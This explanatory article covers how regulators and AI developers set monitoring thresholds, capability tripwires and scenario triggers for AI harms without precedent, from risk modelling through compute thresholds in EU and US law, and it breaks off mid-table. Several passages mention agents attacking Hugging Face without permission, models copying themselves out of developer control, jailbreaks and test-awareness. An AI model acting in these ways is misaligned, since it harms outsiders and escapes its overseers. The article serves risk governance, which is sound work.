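# Monitoring Thresholds and Scenario Triggers for AI Risks That Have Not Yet Caused Documented Harm

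## Why set triggers before harm is documented

In risk regulation, a trigger is a rule that fixes in advance what an authority or a company will do once a measured quantity reaches a set level. Public health agencies, bank supervisors and fisheries managers have used such rules for decades, and they could usually base the level on records of past epidemics, bank failures or catches. AI companies began to write similar rules for their own models in 2023, and legislators have since started to require them. Several of the AI rules guard against harms that have never happened, so nobody can set their levels by counting past cases.

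### The evidence dilemma

A road authority can use crash counts to set a speed limit, but there are no such records for the risk that an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon. The first case could kill many people before anyone could correct the rules. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued during the American debates of 2024 that the whole aim is to prevent the harm that would provide this evidence.

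The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". A premature rule can target the wrong feature of the technology and hold back useful applications, while a late one may come after irreversible harm.

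A regulator who waits could also be only slightly better informed when the danger arrives. Bengio and colleagues observe that capabilities improve from month to month, whereas a major law takes years to draft and put into effect. Tests before release are poor predictors of how models behave in real use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers hold much of the relevant knowledge and have commercial reasons not to share it.

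Researchers disagree about how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should rest on a high standard of evidence, because major legislation on a risk that nobody understands may do more harm than good. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect risks that have no precedent. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke up on its tenth launch. A clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, since a craft that fails on one flight in ten would still complete nine in a row about 39 percent of the time.

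The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and an early-warning system, and Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that make companies produce evidence. They disagree about when to impose burdensome measures that are hard to reverse. A trigger can address this disagreement by imposing lighter duties (testing, reporting, planning) at once and heavier ones only if a specified observation is made later.

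### The parts of a trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. They take this form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Karnofsky worked through a full example about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

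It begins with a *scenario*, a step-by-step written account of how a harm could happen. Some people may want to make such a weapon but lack the training, and few of them can find an expert willing to guide them. A capable model could guide anyone with access to it, which would sharply increase the number of people able to produce a weapon. The scenario also has to explain why ordinary safeguards might fail. Users can sometimes word their prompts to get past a model's refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, may be able to remove the refusals.

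An *indicator* is something measurable that should change before the harm occurs. The ideal indicator would be the result of an experiment in which determined people without expertise tried to produce a weapon, some with the model and some with only textbooks and search engines. The difference between the groups would measure *uplift*, how much better people perform with the model than with other tools. No one can run that experiment safely. Evaluators can instead give participants similarly difficult laboratory tasks using a harmless organism or, far more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. Both are *proxies*, indicators that stand in for a quantity nobody can measure directly.

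The *threshold* is the indicator value at which action is required. Karnofsky's "tripwire" is a dangerous capability, in this case the ability to give advice good enough that a malicious actor would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He recommends acting when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it gets there. The gap between the threshold and the tripwire is a *safety margin* that allows for error and delay. Karnofsky doesn't quantify "substantial", so anyone who adopts this tripwire still has to define it in terms of a test result.

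Someone must also decide how much confidence the decision requires. Easy tests can only help rule out a capability. A model that answers biology questions badly is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that answers them well may or may not be a good one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals" for this situation, which are the hardest relevant tests that evaluators could run in practice within a year or so. If a model does well on those, evaluators have no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky suggests that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

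The last part is the *response*. In the example, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

A *trigger* consists of a threshold, a rule for judging whether it has been crossed, and the response that follows. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework had thresholds but not complete triggers, because it listed critical capability levels and left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level called for.

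Few capabilities justify machinery this elaborate. If a cheap measure would remove a risk, Karnofsky argues, developers should simply take it now. He reserves tripwires for capabilities that

- fit a plausible account of harm and might emerge fairly soon,
- would need difficult safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the weights,
- carry either a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion, and
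- lend themselves to a description precise enough to guide the design of tests.

The damage criterion roughly expresses *expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size and summed over the ways it could occur. If "nontrivial" means 1 percent and "substantial" means 10 percent, both conditions imply an expected harm of $1 billion. Different readings of the two words could change that figure by a factor of ten, and there are no data to choose between them for an event without precedent.

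Karnofsky's main political argument is that people who expect a given capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment. The first group expects to need real safeguards, while the second expects little burden beyond testing. This is persuasive as long as both groups trust the tests. A sceptic who expects frequent false alarms, in which a trigger fires when the danger is absent, has good reason to refuse. An agreement on the form of a commitment can therefore still fail over where to set the threshold.

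### Closer watching, restriction and scenario triggers

Some thresholds should lead only to closer observation or reporting when an indicator crosses them. These are *monitoring thresholds*. For instance, a developer might have to notify an authority and run extra tests once a model exceeds a certain size. A mistake takes only some staff time, so a regulator can set the threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. A trigger for restriction needs better evidence because it delays or limits a product.

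Planners for sea-level rise use the same division. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, a signal gives early warning that a decision point is approaching, and a trigger then starts the change of plan before conditions become harmful. The trigger has to come before the harm because the response takes time, and the interval between them, called *lead time*, has to be long enough for the response to work.

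A *scenario trigger* differs from both because it rests on several observations, agreed in advance as the sign that a described scenario is under way. For the weapons adviser, these might be a strong result on laboratory tests, accounts that repeatedly seek help with successive steps of production, and a suspicious order at a company that sells synthetic DNA. Each has innocent explanations on its own. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, describe the same logic for river floods, where heavier rain or less absorbent ground may be tolerable separately, but a rise in both shows that the flood defences are in trouble. They also caution that two indicators that depend on each other give a false sense of confirmation. A regulator who counts three warning signs may therefore have only one independent piece of evidence.

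### From water management to AI law

Much of this vocabulary comes from adaptive policymaking, an approach to planning for conditions nobody can forecast. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) trace part of this approach to David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people cannot foresee the side effects of a technology under development and should therefore keep their decisions correctable and monitor the effects extensively. In 1993 Dewar and colleagues contributed "signposts", the facts planners track to see whether a plan still holds, and by 2001 Walker and colleagues had attached triggers to them. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the combined method to the Rhine delta. In their scheme, a trigger may lead planners to defend the plan, correct it, exploit a new opportunity or reconsider the plan altogether, a wider choice than most AI commitments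 offer.

Water planning offers AI policy a method more than a track record. Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated their method on a modelled version of a Dutch decision, and they repeat Dewar's warning that watching a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. Rare events make such proof even harder because they leave few observations.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks with capability thresholds for AI between late 2023 and mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.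 The pledge was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, and find that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

In September 2024 Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea from companies to governments. They proposed a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to candidate policy responses, where a condition could be a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely large AI-assisted cyberattacks are could then still agree on what to do if signs of them appeared. Casper and colleagues find the milestones towards this blueprint "unworkably vague", and they are right about the 2024 text, which contains no worked entry with an indicator, a level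 and a response. They also object that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article's call for more evidence carefully, but they do not count against the blueprint itself.

The question of who should write the triggers remained open. Transformer distinguished voluntary commitments, laws that require companies to adopt their own commitments, and commitments written by governments. It preferred the second, arguing that companies under competitive pressure break promises and governments know too little to set the details. Legislators have mostly taken the same approach. After California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) included historical comparisons with other industries in its evidence for policy and devoted a chapter to the thresholds that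 determine which companies a law covers. The state then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York adopted a similar statute. In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These laws generally use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine whom they cover, and they leave much of the choice of capability thresholds to the developer.

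### Which harms have a record

Three of the gravest AI risks have not yet caused documented harm. The first is a mass-casualty attack carried out with decisive help from an AI model. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The second is a lasting loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The third is AI research that accelerates itself, as AI systems build better successors faster than people can supervise the work. Developers already use AI heavily in their own research, which is a capability to watch but not yet a harm.

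Other risks have already caused harm. Scams and non-consensual intimate images made with AI are well documented, and by the end of 2025 criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Since then, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) has linked a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. This was not a lasting loss of control, but it means agents have now acted against outsiders without permission outside laboratory tests.

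Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that documented harms justify immediate safeguards, while emerging harms call for "threshold-based monitoring, scenario triggers, and precaution without false precision". The article is a synthesis and does not test these tools. The choice of tool also depends on what a regulator can observe. The indicators now in use or under discussion fall into five kinds.

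| Kind of indicator | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model's training run exceeds 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities | Gains from computing power spent when the model is in use |
| Capability tests | Novices with the model outperform novices without it on a safe laboratory task | Abilities that the testers fail to draw out |
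| Speed of progress | The length of programming task that AI agents complete reliably doubles faster than before | Whether the new ability can cause harm |
| Incidents | An AI agent enters a computer system without permission | Events that nobody notices or reports |
| Rates across a population | Employment of young workers falls in occupations exposed to AI | Whether AI caused the change |

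## From a scenario to a warning sign that can be measured

When a harm has no past cases, analysts have to derive the indicator from the scenario. They describe, stage by stage, how the harm would happen, find the stage where something now prevents it, and choose a measurement that would change if that barrier weakened.

The written account should include what defenders would do. In Karnofsky's example of a model that is very useful for fraud, early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and limit the losses before they grew very large. A scenario that left out this response would overstate the danger and could lead to an unnecessary trigger.

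### Why the hardest stage matters most

Ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, is a convenient example because its stages are familiar. Suppose that a group has to plan the attack, break into the network, spread to the important machines and collect the ransom, and that 100 groups try this without AI. In this invented example, 80 groups produce a workable plan, 40 of those break in, two of those spread far enough, and one collects the ransom.

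Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01. Each figure is the chance of success for a group that has already passed the earlier stages. The table shows how the overall chance changes when an AI model adds 20 percentage points at one stage and nothing at the others.

| Stage | Without AI | AI helps with planning | AI helps with spreading |
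|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Break in | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread through the network | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Collect the ransom | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |

The score on a test of planning would reach its maximum while the risk rose by only a quarter. A test of spreading through networks would be a much better indicator, because that stage is the bottleneck.

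This reasoning has a limit, because doubling any factor in a product doubles the total. Planning could not double here only because it already succeeded 80 percent of the time. If it had succeeded 10 percent of the time before AI, a rise to 80 percent would have made successful attacks eight times as common, even if the bottleneck had not changed. The analyst therefore needs to know the baseline success rate of every stage, as well as which stage is hardest today.

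If a group can get through a stage in more than one way, it fails only when every route fails, so its chance of success is 1 minus the product of the routes' failure probabilities. Suppose AI opens a second way of spreading through the network that also works 5 percent of the time. The group now gets through the stage with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, and the success rate of the whole attack nearly doubles to 1.95 percent, although neither route has become easier. An indicator that tracks only the familiar route would miss this increase.

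The formula for alternative routes assumes that the routes fail independently. A group that lacks the skill for one route may well lack it for the other, and the true figure is then lower than the formula gives. Some routes also exclude each other, for instance when trying one would expose the attacker and rule out a second attempt.

### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, and developed the method mainly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

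1. Choose the scenarios. In the cyber work, combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which the team cut down by asking which were plausible, common in the past or especially open to help from AI.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
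3. Estimate these quantities without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a standard set of tasks (a benchmark).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given level on the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

The fifth step connects the test to the harm. Experts receive about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that solves it and all easier tasks more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malicious program. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

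In the sixth step, a computer draws one value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting damage, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible annual damage, which supports statements such as "a model that scores above this level gives 90 percent confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". A regulator could then decide how much damage it is willing to tolerate, find the corresponding score, and use that score as a threshold. The risk model also shows which stages are bottlenecks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also highlights this use.

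Modellers must judge how finely to split a scenario. Small stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but each split requires modellers to list specific ways of doing something, and they will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the stages, so that their combined numbers correspond to no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when an expert can estimate the stage directly, or when good data exist for the stage as a whole.

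Analysts can also identify bottlenecks by the resources each step takes, rather than by probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks and defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. They then measured how far AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. Resource use may be easier to observe than probability, but measuring it requires a common unit for time, money and knowledge.

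There is still little evidence that the method works. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he is only one expert, and his field has plentiful records. Because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, the team also tried using language models in place of experts. The models' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, but it is unclear how to interpret the other group's estimates.

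The model makes two simplifications that matter especially for harms without precedent. It makes no allowance for routes that nobody thought of, so it treats them as impossible, and its selection of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both points and defend the second on the grounds that they look only twelve months ahead, when new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

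### Three tests for an indicator

Murray and colleagues use a benchmark as an indicator only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be *unsaturated*, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Once every strong model scores near 100 percent, the test can't distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. Second, other researchers must have validated the benchmark. Third, it must be relevant to the risk, with tasks that resemble what the scenario requires, and experts in the field should confirm this.

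The validation test is the weakest as they apply it, because they judge validation by citations and inclusion in well-known rankings, which show that a benchmark is popular but not that it measures what it should. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) interprets the test more strictly, asking whether others have independently reproduced the results. It therefore rejects a version of a cyber benchmark that OpenAI runs on its own internal set-up, since nobody outside the company can use it to compare other models.

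A benchmark that passes these tests can later fail them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study that applied the six steps to cyberattacks, used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as one of its two main indicators. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93 percent on it, and Anterola and colleagues excluded it as saturated. The experts' month of work on a benchmark can therefore lose much of its value within a year. A regulator who writes a benchmark into a rule needs a procedure for replacing that benchmark.

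### The biological case

Anterola and colleagues used a six-step method to try to derive minimum triggers that all the leading companies could share. For cyberattacks, they found a usable indicator, which is whether a model can take over a simulated company network from start to finish. When they then applied the method to biological weapons, they could not complete all six steps.

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually set two levels, and all three describe the lower one as a model that gives serious help to people with limited training or resources. Anterola and colleagues had less trouble with the policies' wording than with finding a measurement that would show whether a model had reached that level.

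Anterola and colleagues describe a scenario with six stages. The early planning depends mainly on information, which language models are good at supplying. Later stages depend more on materials, physical work and tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing rather than by reading. They judge that these later stages now limit the chance of success.

Most existing tests measure the other end of the chain. OpenAI acknowledges that models have saturated a widely used set of long questions about planning. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. Models could still score higher on that test, but Anterola and colleagues treat a strong result only as a precondition for a trigger, since models already achieve one. Evaluators have no accepted way to measure what AI contributes to the practical stages with the most serious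 consequences. Trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help come closest, but companies have not standardised them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

There is also no baseline for sophisticated biological attacks, which are so rare in the modern era that their base rate is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often an attempt gets through all the stages, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Analysts can improve estimates about cyberattacks by comparing them with breach reports and other records. For biological attacks, careful questioning can make experts' estimates more consistent and add ranges that reflect their uncertainty, but there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

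Anterola and colleagues therefore offer only a "target specification", a description of what a trigger would need. Experts would first estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The trigger would fire if the overall chance of success rose by more than a ratio fixed in advance, for example a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulated cases. Read literally, this rule is cautious, because it would fire once about a tenth of the simulations exceeded the ratio. The gain would also have to come mainly from the practical stages, but no expert estimates exist yet for those stages. A research consortium led by FAR.AI, in which SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling, is working to fill this gap for the European Union.

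The requirement that the gain come from the practical stages is questionable. Anterola and colleagues include it so that better planning, which they think barely changes the overall chance of success, does not set off the trigger. As the ransomware example showed, they are right about planning only if it was already easy before AI. If a lack of knowledge used to stop most untrained people, then supplying that knowledge raises the overall chance of success in proportion, however hard the later stages are. Determining whether lack of knowledge was ever the main obstacle requires evidence about untrained people, which saturated tests of AI models cannot provide.

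The choice of scenario also affects the result. California's frontier AI law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths. The proposed trigger is based on scenarios with far more deaths, so it would activate too late for many attacks that the law covers. Anterola and colleagues chose the larger scale because the companies' own policies refer to it, and they present their trigger as an addition to the legal definition.

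Anterola and colleagues also warn that the practical barriers are weakening. Biological design software, automated laboratories and easier access to automated services could turn some physical problems into information problems, which AI can help solve. The barriers may also be weaker than multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage suggests, because some stages can be completed in more than one way. They conclude that anyone who relies on these barriers should treat them as temporary and keep checking that they still hold.

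### Signposts for assumptions

Military planners have had a method for monitoring such assumptions since the early 1990s. Dewar and colleagues set it out in *Assumption-based planning* (1993), a report for the United States Army by RAND, a policy research institute. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning some plausible event could break them. For each of these, they choose signposts to watch, shaping actions to help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

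For instance, a plan may depend on a few particular people. Their availability is a load-bearing assumption, and a signpost might be one of them starting to look for another job. By the time that person resigns, the planner has little time left to find a replacement. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, therefore includes a section on linking signposts to warning times.

Assumption-based planning starts from a plan, whereas Murray and colleagues start from a harm, so it is useful for finding assumptions that nobody has written down. According to RAND's summary of its book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), many unwelcome surprises stem from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. A company that releases a model with top scores on biological knowledge tests is assuming that practical barriers will stop most people who misuse it. The trends in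 design software and laboratory automation that Anterola and colleagues recommend watching would be natural signposts for that assumption. Stricter checks on orders of biological materials would be a shaping action, and a tested plan for restricting access to the model would be a hedge.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Signposts alone don't set a level at which anyone must act. Haasnoot and colleagues' method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, adds triggers, a sequence of measures and a timetable. Planners set out several possible sequences, work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and switch to another measure before those conditions arrive. Auckland Council, a local government in New Zealand, gives the example of switching measures once floods exceed an agreed frequency.

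The plan for London's flood defences shows how this works over decades. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect the estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. According to the agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan was the first British strategy to make recommendations for a range of possible climates instead of a single forecast. It contains several pathways and a procedure for switching between them.

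*Taking an adaptive approach* describes what the agency monitors. Every five years, the agency reviews the number of people, homes and businesses in the estuary, the habitat for wildlife and the condition of the flood defences. It also tracks climate projections, including the rate of sea-level rise, along with government policy and scientific guidance. It updates the plan every ten years. Population and the condition of the defences matter even if the sea level does not change, because a growing population increases the damage a flood would do and an ageing wall makes a flood more likely.

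The largest decision concerns replacing the Thames Barrier, which protects London from high tides. To date such a decision, planners estimate when the existing defence will stop being adequate and subtract the time needed to choose, approve, finance and build its successor. If a new barrier had to be working by 2070 and took 30 years from decision to completion, the decision would be due in 2040. Water levels would not yet be dangerous by then, so the trigger has to be based on projections and the time needed to replace the barrier.

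*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that, in the first full review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for deciding on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. It also brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. All the options for replacing the barrier remain open until the decision. The agency changed the dates because of its evidence, without waiting for a disaster to prove the old ones wrong.

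A decision date worked out backwards is only as reliable as the estimate of when the danger will arrive, and the dates here may move again. On 6 August 2026 the agency added a summary of a 15-year monitoring review to its web page for the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*. Later that month the Russian news agency RIA Novosti relayed a Financial Times report that London would need the new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. In the example above, that would move the completion date to 2050 and the decision to 2020, which has already passed. Planners would then have to speed up the works or strengthen the existing defences until the new barrier is ready.

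AI regulators would face a harder version of the problem. Engineers can calculate how much water a wall of a given height will hold back, but nobody can predict the number of attacks from a benchmark score with similar confidence. The sea also rises slowly enough for a review every five years, whereas Cybench went from a main indicator to a saturated one in about seven months.

### Has anyone used these methods for AI?

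No published work appears to have applied assumption-based planning or dynamic adaptive policy pathways to AI by name, but several authors recommend something similar in general terms. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) advises policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate policy, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* proposes adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Xavier combines capability monitoring with conditional controls in a framework for public institutions. These works argue for an approach but do not work out a set of pathways, levels and dates.

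RAND has come closest in its own exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each scenario is both an emergency and a "signpost on a path to a transformative AI future". "Signpost" has a looser meaning here than in Dewar's method, because it refers to an imagined event for people to discuss, which isn't tied to an assumption or measured by any agency. Such exercises can still help with the first step of a derivation, since participants may notice stages and responses that a single author would leave out.

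Company policies have triggers, but each covers only one type of danger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) lists scenarios that fall between them. For example, a cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biological laboratory, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control and then fail to improve itself. In the laboratory case, the cyber team and the biology team could each find the model below their own threshold even though the combined danger was serious. A scenario trigger could cover that gap if the two teams agreed beforehand which observations to pool and who would act on them.

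## Training compute as a threshold for oversight

Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, so lawmakers who want to act before release have mostly used training compute to decide which developers need closer oversight. Developers have to reserve chips and electricity before a large training run starts, so they know in advance roughly how much compute it will use. Larger runs have also generally produced more capable models, which makes compute a rough proxy for capability.

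Large training runs are hard to hide because they occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and leave traces with cloud providers, chip suppliers and power companies. Regulators still depend mainly on the developer's own count of the compute used. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on compute providers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the later California and New York laws place duties only on developers.

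### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and training uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

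Training compute can be estimated for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, because the company published the model's size and the amount of training data. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

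Training compute can also be estimated from hardware use. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, on chips rated at roughly 990 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 40 percent of that speed, the total was about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 15 percent, which matters little unless a model is close to the threshold.

The formula overestimates compute for many newer models if it includes all their parameters, because these models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

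Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 26N operations per trained token, and counting only the training step would miss more than three-quarters of them. The law therefore has to specify which operations count. California's law includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The recitals of the EU AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

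### The European presumption

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The procedure has three steps:

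1. The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it. Notice can therefore come before training ends.
2. The provider may argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model remains in the class.

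A provider with a model in this class must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The compute figure creates only a presumption, so the provider can challenge a wrong classification. The provider has to supply the evidence, which is reasonable because it knows far more about the model than the Commission does.

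The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

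The Commission must also revise the compute threshold when technical change requires it. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. This is much quicker than amending the Act itself.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added two more compute figures. Training compute above roughly 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, indicates that a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to the basic duties. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

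### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California and New York add a revenue test for "large" developers, and Illinois also has a separate category for large developers.

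| Law | Who is covered | What crossing the threshold sets off |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 | A public report on each new frontier model, incident reporting, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53, large developers | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also a published safety framework, catastrophic-risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
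| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of a model above 10^26, with the main duties on those above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of a model above 10^26, with some duties only on large developers | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit of large developers |

SB 53 covers developers once they have started training such a model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Crossing the compute threshold requires a large company to set its own capability thresholds but doesn't restrict the model.

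A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes a proposed revenue test of $100 million as a way to avoid over-burdening start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators raised the figure to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. The Department of Technology will instead advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, and any change needs a new law.

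The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers using a $100 million threshold for spending on compute. It also covered some models trained on the outputs of a frontier model. The governor's amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the law might prove too narrow, since models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 gives no agency the power to designate such a model in the meantime. A year after the law passed, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still included the choice of which companies to cover among the main decisions in implementing it.

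### How a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C ÷ g^t after t years. The requirement falls tenfold after log 10 ÷ log g years, which is about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold annually and about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. The table shows this decline for a capability that initially requires 10^26 operations.

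| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
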